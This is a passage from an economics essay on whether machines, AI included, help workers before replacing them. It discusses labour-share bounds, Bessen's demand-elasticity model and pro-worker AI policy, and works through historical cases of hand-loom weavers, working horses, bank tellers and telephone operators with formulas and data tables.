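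He puts a number on it. Let AI take over 85 percent of the economy completely, including software, law, accounting and most of medicine. Suppose the other 15 percent of spending goes to things like elder care, live performance, therapy and skilled trades, and that at least 30 percent of that spending pays for human labour. Labour's share of all spending, *S*, is then at least

S ≥ 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

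or 4.5 percent. Albrecht calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is only as firm as the two numbers in it. If human-intensive spending shrank to 1 percent, the bound would be 0.3 percent. He is right that a small share needn't mean a small income. If labour's share fell from 60 percent to 4.5 percent, workers as a group would earn as much as before once the economy had grown about thirteenfold.

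The economist Philip Trammell disputes the 15 percent, in effect, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with the best case for the other side. Some goods are "human-intrinsic", which means that having a person do them is part of what the customer is buying, as at a concert. He describes a consumer's satisfaction, *u*, with machine-made goods *K* and human services *L*:

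u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and people at most one. Yet if *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows, nearly all spending eventually goes to labour. Labour's share is 12 percent when *K* is 2, 52 percent when *K* is 5 and 99 percent when *K* is 10. This happens because machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing, while human services remain scarce.

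Trammell thinks this probably won't happen, because the formula treats growth in machine-made goods as more and more of the same thing. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used it to predict that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend everything else on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today, even though many people still like it, because companies kept inventing other drinks. AI could invent new goods far faster. Human services also take up customers' time, so people may skip even a free concert if they have something much better to do.

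Albrecht replies that new AI products would have to draw spending away from every human-intensive category at once. He cites research that attributes over 75 percent of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing to services to rising incomes, which led people to want more services, and under a quarter to changing prices. In experiments he describes, people paid 44 percent more for human-made art when others couldn't have it, and 21 percent more for AI-made art under the same condition.

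The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. For most of that history only people could provide the services, so we can't tell whether customers wanted a person or just the haircut. Trammell cites work by Joachim Hubmer, who finds that richer Americans do spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of income still fell as the country got richer because firms kept finding new uses for machines. Albrecht's reply also doesn't support his figure of 4.5 percent. If a single human-intensive category survives, labour's share stays above zero, but it could be far below that figure.

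Trammell and Albrecht disagree less than their titles suggest. Trammell says that if labour's share settled below 5 percent, the effects on inequality and on who influences the future would be much the same as if it fell to zero. Albrecht's bound is below 5 percent. He has a good argument that human work won't vanish completely, but the work that remains may not give workers much economic weight, as Trammell persuasively argues.

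In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) argues that people and AI aren't perfect substitutes, because AI will be much better than people at some tasks and only a little better at others. People can then specialise in the tasks where AI's advantage is smallest and trade for the rest, so their labour keeps some value. Trammell accepts that wages would rise in the simplest models of this kind. Tabarrok's critics reply that specialising won't secure people a living wage if another machine worker costs less than a person's food, as can happen in Hanson's model.

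None of this keeps accountants working in accounting. Albrecht's calculation assumes that AI has taken over the whole profession, and the people who still earn a living in that scenario are carers, therapists and musicians. Their work could last for generations without involving them in what machines do elsewhere.

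## The view that demand, organisation and choice decide the order

The previous two views explain the order by how well machines perform compared with people. Other writers think the technology itself doesn't determine whether machines help workers before replacing them. In their view, the same machine can add jobs in one industry and remove them in another, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls, whether firms reorganise the service around the machine, and what firms and governments decide to build and pay for.

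### How better machines can add jobs

The economist James Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, sets out the argument about demand using cloth. Let *A* be the yards of cloth a worker makes in an hour, *L* the hours worked and *w* the hourly wage. Competition keeps the price of a yard, *p*, equal to the cost of the labour in it:

p = w / A

At that price customers buy *D(p)* yards, so the hours of work needed are:

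L = D(p) / A

Better machines raise *A*. As in the invented claims office, each unit then takes less work but also costs less, so customers buy more. *Demand elasticity*, ε, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent, and it decides which effect is larger. With wages fixed, a 1 percent rise in *A* lowers the price by 1 percent and raises purchases by ε percent, while each yard takes 1 percent less work. In logarithms, the net effect on hours is:

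d ln L / d ln A = ε − 1

Hours of work therefore rise with productivity if ε is greater than one and fall if it is less than one. The speed of technical progress affects only how fast they change. Bessen points out that where demand is elastic enough and people still do part of the work, faster progress in AI would create jobs faster.

Elasticity can change as the price falls. Bessen takes the explanation from Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that if stone became cheaper, people would put it to new uses, such as paving roads or replacing brick. When a good is very expensive, people buy it only for its most valuable uses, so a lower price leads them to buy it for many others. Once it is cheap, they already use it for nearly everything they want, so a further price cut adds little demand. In a later summary of his work, Bessen writes that the average American adult had one set of clothing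 in the early nineteenth century, while most people had full closets by the middle of the twentieth.

A hypothetical cloth market shows how this affects jobs. Customers have 1,000 possible uses for a yard of cloth, with values spread evenly from $0 to $10, and they buy a yard for every use worth more than the price. Weavers earn $9 an hour.

| Yards per hour | Price | Yards sold | Demand elasticity | Hours of work |
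|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9.00 | 100 | 9.0 | 100 |
| 1.5 | $6.00 | 400 | 1.5 | 267 |
| 1.8 | $5.00 | 500 | 1.0 | 278 |
| 3 | $3.00 | 700 | 0.43 | 233 |
| 9 | $1.00 | 900 | 0.11 | 100 |
| 18 | $0.50 | 950 | 0.05 | 53 |

Hours of work nearly triple, then fall to about half their starting level. The machine helps the weaver in the same way in every row, so hours don't fall because it has learned to weave alone. Bessen proves that hours also rise and then fall if the values follow a normal, lognormal or exponential distribution, as long as the price starts high enough and falls far enough.

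### Cotton, steel and cars

In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) compared this account with two centuries of American data on three industries. He assumed a lognormal distribution of values and estimated the elasticity of demand at the start and end of each series.

| Industry | Elasticity at the start | Elasticity at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
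| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

A 1 percent rise in productivity would have increased the work in cotton mills by about 1.1 percent at the 1810 figure, but reduced it by about 1 percent at the 1995 figure.

During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. Leaving imports aside, the industry needed over three times as much labour at the end of the century as at the beginning (100 / 30 ≈ 3.3). The extra work didn't necessarily go to the people who had made cloth before. In Britain, hand-loom weavers' earnings collapsed as factories spread.

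Production jobs in American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth later fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and those in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen attributes some of the decline to foreign trade, especially since the mid-1990s, but most of it to technology and changing demand.

According to Bessen, productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates while employment was rising and while it was falling, so faster improvement in the machines does not explain why employment began to fall. Rising incomes also explain little of the early boom in demand. Between 1810 and 2011, American output per person rose thirtyfold, but output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold, and prices fell accordingly.

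Bessen's estimates call for more caution than these comparisons. His curves fit the consumption data very closely, but many smooth curves would fit a series that climbs for a century and then levels off, and the elasticities at either end depend on the shape he chose. The robot studies he reviews variously found job gains, job losses and no change. His model allows for all three results, so the studies support it only weakly. A better test would be to measure an industry's elasticity before new machines arrive and then check whether employment changes as the model predicts.

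### When the rule stops working

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, applies the same reasoning to programmers. The United States had 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Output per developer grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Software output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year. If output kept growing at 9.3 percent and output per developer at 6.0 percent, the number of developers would rise by about 3 percent a year (1.093 / 1.060 ≈ 1.03).

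These figures show that demand grew faster than productivity, but not that lower prices were the reason. Companies may have wanted more software anyway, perhaps to add AI to their products, and that demand could fade while productivity kept rising. Bessen calls the data since 2022 only suggestive. He says the growth in jobs could end if customers stopped wanting new or better software, or if producing software stopped requiring people.

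Bessen's model covers only the loss of demand. In it, a better machine always reduces the hours of work needed for each yard of cloth but never eliminates them. Bessen acknowledges this, and he limited his 2018 conclusions to the next 10 or 20 years, partly because AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations. The model can explain why jobs in an industry grow and then shrink while people still do some of the work, but it can't predict when machines will do all of it.

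The rule about elasticity can fail well before then. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market with 25 firms and 300 people, then let AI systems apply for the same jobs at 70 percent of the human wage. Demand elasticity was 2, comfortably above Bessen's threshold. Firms expanded from 250 positions to 312, but AI took about a third of the filled jobs, and 12 fewer people had work than without AI. At an elasticity of 1.5, nearly 22 fewer had work. The loss fell to about two people at an elasticity of 4, and at 8 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

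Surprisingly, people did worst when AI cost as much as they did, with 28 fewer of them in work. Firms then had little reason to expand, but AI systems still filled many of the openings because they could apply for jobs every period without searching. Fofanah chose the parameters for illustration and held wages fixed, so the results are not a forecast. They do show why an elasticity slightly above one protects workers only if firms still need people to meet the extra demand.

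Bessen thought complete replacement was rare. He checked what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could largely attribute to automation. This is a useful check on predictions that whole occupations are about to vanish, but it misses large job losses, since an occupation that has lost nine tenths of its workers still exists. It also leaves out telegraph operators, who lost their occupation because newer technology made the telegraph obsolete, not because a machine took over their tasks.

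### Rebuilding the service

David Oks argues in a March 2026 essay on bank tellers that redesigning a whole service displaces more workers than automating tasks within it. A machine that takes over some tasks leaves the rest of the service in place, along with the people it needs, while a new way of providing the service may not need those people. In Tadepalli's summary of Oks's example, cash machines did part of the tellers' work but also led banks to want more branches, which needed tellers. Later the iPhone let customers bank without visiting a branch, although nobody had designed it to imitate a teller.

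If Oks is right, forecasters who compare machines with workers task by task may be measuring the wrong thing. Perfect data on how well machines count cash would not have helped anyone predict how phones would affect tellers' jobs.

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, draws a more optimistic lesson from a similar contrast. If Jeff Bezos had automated bookshops by replacing the cashiers with robots, costs might have fallen a little. Amazon instead reinvented the bookshop, offering far more titles, customer reviews and shopping at any hour. Brynjolfsson presents this as an argument for augmentation, because the online shop created value that robot cashiers could not have. The example fits Oks's argument just as well, because an online shop doesn't need cashiers, human or robot.

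Redesign can also create many jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues report that Amazon added more than 1.5 million between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Pay was low because most people had the skills or could learn them quickly. Oks's argument is therefore stronger as a warning to people in a particular occupation than as a prediction about total employment.

Brynjolfsson also gives a reason to expect firms to automate tasks before they redesign the business. Managers find it easier to hand one task at a time to a machine than to rebuild the business, because they can leave everything else alone and measure the improvement. Machines could therefore help workers in an occupation first and replace them later, even if no machine ever matched those workers at their own tasks. The help would last until firms reorganised or a new competitor arrived with no old business to rebuild. AI's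 scores on tests of those tasks would then be a poor guide to how soon workers would be replaced.

### Can anyone choose AI that helps?

If the order depends partly on what managers find easy, governments might be able to change it by changing the incentives, and Brynjolfsson wants them to try. He argues that workers keep their bargaining power over pay and in politics when machines augment them, because firms still need people to create value. If machines imitate people instead, that power passes to whoever controls the machines, partly because an employer can't own what a worker knows but can own the same knowledge once it is in a computer. People without power then have no way to improve their position, which is the trap in his title.

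He thinks researchers, managers and policymakers favour imitation too much. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know such abilities are possible. Managers want to cut labour costs, usually the largest item in their budgets. American tax law adds to the bias. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. The government would collect far more from a company that made $1 billion in profit with a thousand employees than from one that made the same profit with none.

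Acemoglu and colleagues call the alternative "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Only the last of their three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics clearly meets this definition. The first guides untrained people through repairs, so airlines no longer have to pay for a trained mechanic's skills. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it may also let novices compete with veterans. The third prepares mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet, so few existing workers could lose out to the newcomers.

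They also explain why a firm might choose automation that makes it less productive. Suppose a firm earns $10 million, of which $4 million goes to workers with rare skills. A machine that makes those workers easy to replace reduces the firm's earnings to $9 million and the workers' share to $1 million, so the owners get $8 million instead of $6 million. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks for which workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

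Tadepalli replies that "pro-worker" describes an economy, not a tool, because the value of workers' skills depends on how demand changes. His fertiliser example fits Bessen's formula, with an elasticity of demand for food well below one.

The American patent office's search tool, More Like This, is harder to classify. It helps examiners find earlier inventions similar to the one in an application, and takes seconds where the old software took hours. Acemoglu and colleagues call it pro-worker only tentatively. If examiners use the time saved to make deeper comparisons that weren't feasible before, their expertise becomes more valuable, but if they only do the same work faster, the tool may just save labour. Tadepalli argues that the answer depends on whether the office hires fewer examiners as a result, which a research funder couldn't learn by studying the software.

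Acemoglu and colleagues concede much of this. They compare the app Amazon uses to manage its Flex delivery drivers with an assistant that guides cleaners through their work and was developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. They guess that the two are technically similar and attribute the difference between them to "intention rather than technology".

Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects to the definition of "pro-worker". Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill may lower the pay of those who already had it. By that definition, he writes, universal education would not be clearly pro-worker either. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) had already argued in *The Turing Transformation*, replying to Brynjolfsson, that a machine's effects on different workers depend more on whose tasks it automates than on whether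 it automates any.

Tadepalli is right that nobody can tell whether a tool is pro-worker just by inspecting it. An AI company's promise to augment people, such as the one he quotes from OpenAI's Sam Altman in May 2026, is therefore weak evidence about future jobs. But a tool's design matters. An airline whose software can guide an untrained person through any repair has little reason to pay for certified mechanics. If cheaper maintenance increases demand, the airline may hire more people, but their pay can still be lower.

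The two sides are closer on policy. Tadepalli rejects proposals to change the technology directly through public purchasing, research grants and prizes. He considers it coherent to change incentives, such as by taxing hiring and software equally or giving workers a say in how firms use AI, but he regards these measures as redistribution. They could also change the technology. If hiring became cheaper relative to software, firms would want different software, and no official would have to decide which tools were pro-worker. Brynjolfsson sees a similar advantage in broad tax and training measures, because he concedes that complements and substitutes can be hard to tell apart in practice.

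AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from an American think tank, is more sceptical. It argues that millions of business decisions, rather than a plan from Washington, shape the effects of technology. That is a good reason to doubt that governments can choose the order precisely, but taxes also influence business decisions.

### Where the three views part

Tawil sorts the debate about AI and jobs by two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strong the forces creating new jobs are. He places Amodei among the alarmed and Acemoglu among the patient. Disagreement about whether machines help workers before replacing them, and about what that means for takeoff, depends on six further questions.

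- How often do machines help workers before replacing them? Anyone who expects stages needs this order to be common, including among machines that nobody remembers. Anyone who expects lasting complementarity should be able to point to many machines that have helped for generations. If demand and organisation decide, similar machines should produce different sequences in different markets.

- How long does the help last? Licklider allowed for anything from 10 years to 500. Employment in cotton mills grew for over a century, but that shows how long customers kept wanting much more cloth, which is different from how long the machines would need people.

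- Do people add anything after parity? In the simplest O-ring arithmetic they don't, but people who make different mistakes from the machine might, if they know when to overrule it.

- Is AI still mainly an assistant? Growing employment among software developers suggests that people still contribute a good deal there. Yet most business use of Claude through the programming interface already fits automation patterns, and firms can take years to change their staffing.

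- Will the last human tasks slow takeoff? A *weak link* is a task that limits total output however fast the other tasks become. A few weak links that only people can handle could hold AI progress to a human pace, unless companies find a way to redesign the work without them, as Amazon did with the cashier.

- Will people keep their oversight roles? Some checking would remain for people if, as Li and colleagues argue, the last part of a task costs too much to automate. Otherwise these jobs may depend on laws or customers that require a person.

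## Cases where machines helped first and replaced later

Hand-loom weavers, working horses and bank tellers are familiar cases of workers that machines helped first and replaced later. People remember them because they fit this pattern, so they can show how it happened but not how common it is. In each case, one technology brought most of the gains and a different one caused most of the replacement, so watching the first improve would have given little warning of the second.

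### Hand-loom weavers

Cotton workers spin raw cotton into yarn, then weave the yarn into cloth. Machines transformed spinning first. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's spinning mule in 1780, and about 300 hours with the power-assisted mules of 1795. Spinners could now make far more cheap yarn, which people still had to weave on hand looms, mostly at home.

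Weavers' pay rose so high that farmers had to raise wages to keep their labourers, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history. Sydney Chapman's *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904) quotes an employer, William Radcliffe, who remembered weavers' cottages with mahogany clocks and silver sugar tongs. Weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week in the best years, from about 1780 to 1800.

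Weavers of muslin and other fine cloth did well, but in 1793 a diarist in Oldham wrote that weavers of fustian, a coarser cloth, could hardly earn enough for necessities. Chapman suggests that fine cloth had taken some of the demand for coarse cloth. Coarse weaving was also easy to learn, and people who failed at fine work fell back on it.

Most of the figures below come from a 1910 series by the statistician George Henry Wood, which Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce. The power loom counts come from nineteenth-century inquiries. The factory workers include spinners, who were still the majority in 1833. A shilling (s) was 12 pence (d).

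| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Power looms | Hand-loom weaver's weekly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 | – | – |
| 1801 | 164,000 | 83,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | – | 20s |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 107,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 14,150 | 8s 3d |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 187,000 | – | 6s 3d |
| 1833 | 213,000 | 208,000 | 100,000 | – |
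| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 | – | – |
| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 | – | – |

The power loom eventually replaced the weavers, but it worked poorly for decades. Edmund Cartwright invented it in the 1780s and lost a fortune trying to make it pay. Workers had to keep stopping the early looms to dress the warp, which meant treating the lengthwise threads to withstand the strain of weaving. The looms also kept running when a thread broke. Radcliffe and a mechanic, Thomas Johnson, found a way to dress the warp beforehand in 1803 and 1804, and other inventors gradually dealt with the breakages.

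As late as 1819, the mill owner John Kennedy doubted that power looms saved enough labour to justify their cost, since one person could mind only two. Such doubts soon faded. In the first decade of the nineteenth century a power loom was hardly faster than a hand loom, but by the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as fast. One boy with two looms could then produce as much as fifteen weavers working at home.

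Weavers' pay fell long before the number of weavers did. Between 1806 and 1820 their average wage dropped by 59 percent, while their number rose by 30 percent. Employment stayed near its peak until 1831, then fell by 83 percent in 19 years. Someone who looked only at employment in 1820 would have seen a growing trade. By then a family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, was earning 23 shillings a week, down from 52 in 1814, and by 1833 it was earning 12.

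Many weavers stayed because they had few alternatives. Other Lancashire trades weren't hiring enough people, and the first weaving factories mostly employed women and children. Some weavers also preferred poverty at home to working under a factory overseer. Their low wages kept hand looms in use. Employers saved almost nothing by using machines for cheap cloth, according to *The Industrial Revolution*.

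Historians disagree about why pay collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson mainly blame the power loom, and add that workers had no right to vote or bargain collectively. But the power loom came too late to explain the first part of the fall. *The Industrial Revolution* puts weavers' pay in 1808 at about half its 1800 level, and Britain still had only 2,400 power looms in 1813. The book describes an overcrowded trade that had also lost customers on the continent, where German manufacturers were weaving English yarn themselves. High pay had attracted newcomers to work that was easy to learn, and their competition then drove pay down. The power loom better explains why wages never recovered and why the occupation disappeared.

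Economists also disagree about how much real wages rose for British workers as a whole. Gregory Clark estimates that the average rose 51 percent between 1815 and 1851, while Robert Allen estimates 25 percent, mostly because they measure prices differently. Weavers' real wages collapsed by either measure of prices.

Rioters attacked spinning machines in 1779, but the protests died down as displaced spinners found work in weaving. Many economists wrongly concluded that new machinery would always be this painless. In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told Parliament that machines did not reduce the need for workers, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

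Even in the first stage, the machines that helped weavers replaced hand spinners. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that hand spinning had employed about 700,000 people in Britain, nearly all of them women, before machines took over the work. Humphries and Schneider (2018) point out in *Stranded spinsters* that the usual examples of workers hurt by technology include the weavers but leave out these spinners.

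One technology helped the weavers and a different one replaced them. No improvement to a spinning mule would have enabled it to weave. But the two technologies were connected through the factories, because mill owners who already spun yarn by machine added weaving sheds to their mills.

### Working horses

From about 1750, English canals let a horse tow roughly 50 times the weight it could pull in a cart. Some observers expected hauliers to need far fewer horses, but *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that the amount of freight grew. Nobody knows whether the canal routes ended up with more horses than the roads they replaced, but overall demand for horses held steady or rose.

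Railways replaced horses on long routes. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Railways therefore complemented horses overall, even though they made no horse better at its job. According to Albrecht, the number of horses in the United States grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million by 1920.

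Cars, lorries and tractors ended the growth. Early tractors could do only some of a horse's work. In a 1915 booklet, a tractor maker assured farmers that they would always have to keep some horses for light jobs, and a farming magazine said that year that tractors would relieve horses of their heaviest burdens. As late as 1940, most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19 percent had both animals and a tractor, and 5 percent had only a tractor, according to figures from the economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode.

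Accounts conflict on how fast American horses disappeared. Andy Jones writes in *Horses* that 90 percent vanished between 1930 and 1950. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number had fallen 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960. They can't both be right. If the 30 percent of the peak left in 1950 were a tenth of the 1930 number, there would have been three times as many horses in 1930 as at the peak.

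Albrecht's figures support the slower decline. He puts farm horses and mules at roughly 3 million in 1960, 11 percent of the 27.3 million horses in 1920. The comparison is loose, since the later figure includes mules but excludes horses kept off farms. Still, a fall of about 90 percent seems right for the four decades after 1920 and much too large for the two decades Jones gives. The decline did speed up towards the end, as half of the horses left in 1950 were gone by 1960.

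Many farmers kept their old animals after buying machines. About 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940, and federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000 of them.

#### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Tabarrok's argument that people can specialise where AI's lead is smallest relies on comparative advantage. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows with an example that horses had a comparative advantage too.

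Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of freight, where a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile. A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but in the time it takes to plough an acre it could haul 10 ton-miles, while the horse could haul only 5 in the time it takes to plough one. A farmer who has both should therefore use the horse for ploughing, because each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

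If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, a horse that hauls 10 ton-miles a day brings in $1. If it costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it. Comparative advantage determines which job the horse should do, but not whether that job covers the cost of keeping it.

The horse can also lose value without getting worse at its work. If a new tractor ploughs 10 acres a day and hauls no more than before, an acre of the horse's ploughing frees the tractor to haul only 5 ton-miles, so the horse now brings in 50 cents.

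Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, which should have helped horses stay in work. In the comments, the essay's author suggested that feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse, and that stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not get cheaper in the same way. A reader added that horses may have become less useful off the farm once roads were rebuilt for cars.

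#### Where the analogy with people fails

In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that technology might replace workers as it had replaced horses. His warning seemed plausible in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 percent, but unemployment has mostly been far lower since. This is weak evidence that AI won't replace workers, because a prediction that horses would be replaced would also have been wrong for centuries, until machines could do nearly all of their work.

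Albrecht thinks the horse analogy fails because horses "basically had one job", whereas people can move to whatever customers spend their savings on next. He notes that labour gets 67 percent of the value added in the American industries that use the most software, against 55 percent in those that use the least. But horses also had several jobs, and the railways created more for them. Most of the software in his comparison had a narrow use, as the railways did, so his figures are weak evidence about AI that can also do the new jobs.

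Unlike horses, people can also retrain, buy shares in the companies that make the machines, and vote to tax those machines. Shares and votes could keep people out of poverty even if nobody needed their labour. That is a reason to expect people to fare better than horses did, but not to expect them to have jobs.

In a comment under the horse essay, its author sketches a model of when wages would hold up. Investors can put their money into equipment for workers or into robots that work alone. Let *H* be how productive people are with their equipment, and *R* how productive the robots are. If labour gets the usual two thirds of the income from work that people do with equipment, then:

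wage = constant × H^1.5 / R^0.5

Better robots lower wages because they draw investment away from workers' equipment. Wages stay level if that equipment improves about a third as fast as the robots. If robots improve by 10 percent a year and workers' equipment by 1.5 percent, wages fall by about 2.5 percent a year and halve in 27 years. The author guesses that no comparable equipment for horses improved much between 1910 and 1960. People would be in a better position than horses were if inventors kept improving workers' tools, but wages would still fall if the tools improved too slowly.

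Whether the same technology first helped horses and then replaced them depends on how broadly one defines the technology. Canals could not have developed into tractors, but locomotives and tractors both had engines, and Jones treats two centuries of engines as a single technology that kept improving. By his definition, engines first raised the demand for horses and then ended it, and "AI" is at least as broad a category as "engines".

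### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over some of bank tellers' most common tasks, such as paying out cash and accepting deposits. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) cites data James Bessen collected showing that the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly, though many people had expected the machines to eliminate them. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) reports that between 1985 and 2002, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 60,000 to 352,000, and the number of tellers from 500,000 to 527,000.

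The usual explanation is that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. ATM Marketplace, a trade site, gives the standard figures. In the average urban market, the number of tellers needed to run a branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Multiplying the two changes gives the number of urban tellers in 2004 as a share of the number in 1988:

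(13 / 20) × 1.43 = 0.93

That is a 7 percent fall. Banks would have needed 54 percent more branches just to keep the number of urban tellers level.

The national figures can still be right, because they cover different years and include tellers outside the urban markets. The branch figures explain why so few teller jobs disappeared, but people often wrongly cite them to explain an increase in tellers.

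A longer series makes the cash machine look even less helpful. *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* (Lewis, 2026) gives just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* provides the official figure for 2025 and the official projection for 2035. The growth rates are approximate because the sources may count tellers differently.

| Year | Tellers | Average change per year since the previous date |
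|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 300,000 | – |
| 1985 | 500,000 | +3.5% |
| 2002 | 527,000 | +0.3% |
| 2010 | 600,000 | +1.6% |
| 2025 | 339,200 | −3.7% |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | −1.4% |

About two thirds of the growth in teller employment between 1970 and 2010 came before 1986, when cash machines were still fairly scarce. Growth nearly stopped in the years when the machines spread fastest. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes teller employment from 1980 to 2010 as broadly stable, which is a fairer summary than the claim that cash machines created teller jobs.

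Banks also opened branches because the law changed. Many American states had long restricted branching. They relaxed the rules from the 1970s onwards, and a 1994 federal law allowed banks to open branches across state lines. Some of the new branches would probably have opened even if cash machines had never been introduced.

We can roughly estimate how much this matters from the urban figures, assuming that branches would have kept their 20 tellers without cash machines. If cash machines caused all the new branches, the number of tellers would have stayed level without them, so the machines reduced it by 7 percent. If deregulation caused all the new branches, the number of tellers would have grown by 43 percent without cash machines, so the machines reduced it by 35 percent. The true reduction is probably somewhere in between.

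Cash machines may have done more for the tellers who remained. With less cash to count, tellers could spend more time advising customers and selling them other services. Lewis cites some evidence that banks began hiring more tellers with degrees and paying them more, though these weren't necessarily the same tellers who had counted the cash.

The steep decline in teller jobs came with mobile banking. Schickling dates the change to around 2010, when customers began using their phones for tasks that had required a branch visit. The share of bank customers who mainly used a branch fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025, and the number of tellers fell by 43 percent between 2010 and 2025. Oks's argument about redesigned services is based on this case. The law played a part here too, as a statute passed in 2000 had given electronic signatures the same standing as ink.

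Phones may not be the only cause. ABA Banking Journal (2021) reports that the number of American banks fell by nearly half between 2000 and 2020, partly through mergers, and that the merged banks mostly closed branches that overlapped. But mergers were already under way before 2010, while the number of tellers was still rising, so they don't explain why that number began to fall when it did. They may well have made the decline steeper, because a bank that has just bought its neighbour can close a branch more easily if few customers still visit it.

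Schickling compares today's AI to the cash machine, and expects serious disruption only when firms reorganise their work around AI. Bank tellers' biggest job losses did come from this kind of reorganisation, which supports his view. The earlier period is less reassuring, because cash machines were already reducing the staff of each branch while total teller employment looked healthy.

Cash machines first helped bank tellers, and the later replacement came mostly from a different technology, the smartphone, which no improvement to cash machines would have produced. But cash machines are still improving, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects them to displace more tellers. Newer models can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, and video kiosks let a teller in one place serve customers at several branches. Both reduce the number of tellers a branch needs, as the original machines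 did. In the 1990s, banks offset most of that reduction by opening new branches, but they are now closing branches.

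## Cases of immediate replacement and of lasting assistance

Weavers, horses and bank tellers gained from machines for years before machines replaced them. Machines replaced some other workers without helping them first, and have helped others for decades without replacing them.

### Telephone operators

Until the 1920s, an operator connected nearly every American telephone call by plugging wires into a switchboard. A dial telephone sent electrical pulses to switches at the exchange, which completed local calls without an operator. A telephone company spent two or three years preparing for the changeover, but it took a few minutes. The dial took over local calls without first making operators better at connecting them.

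Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measured what happened next. In 1920, about 2 percent of working women in the United States were telephone operators. Operators made up roughly half the workforce of AT&T, then the country's largest employer. AT&T converted its network one exchange or city at a time and didn't finish until 1978, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities before and after the switch with cities that had not switched. They found the conversion dates in company archives and old newspapers. Their main sample was 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched.

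The comparison would be misleading if cities switched because their job markets were unusual. Larger cities switched earlier, so the study adjusts for population. Some of the timing, though, was close to accidental. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. That number had been growing faster than the city's population in the decades before, so local employment figures showed no sign of the coming drop, and national figures were even more misleading.

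| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators in other industries | Share of AT&T's Bell telephones with dials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1920 | 134,600 | 5,700 | – |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 32% |
| 1940 | 152,700 | 41,200 | 60% |

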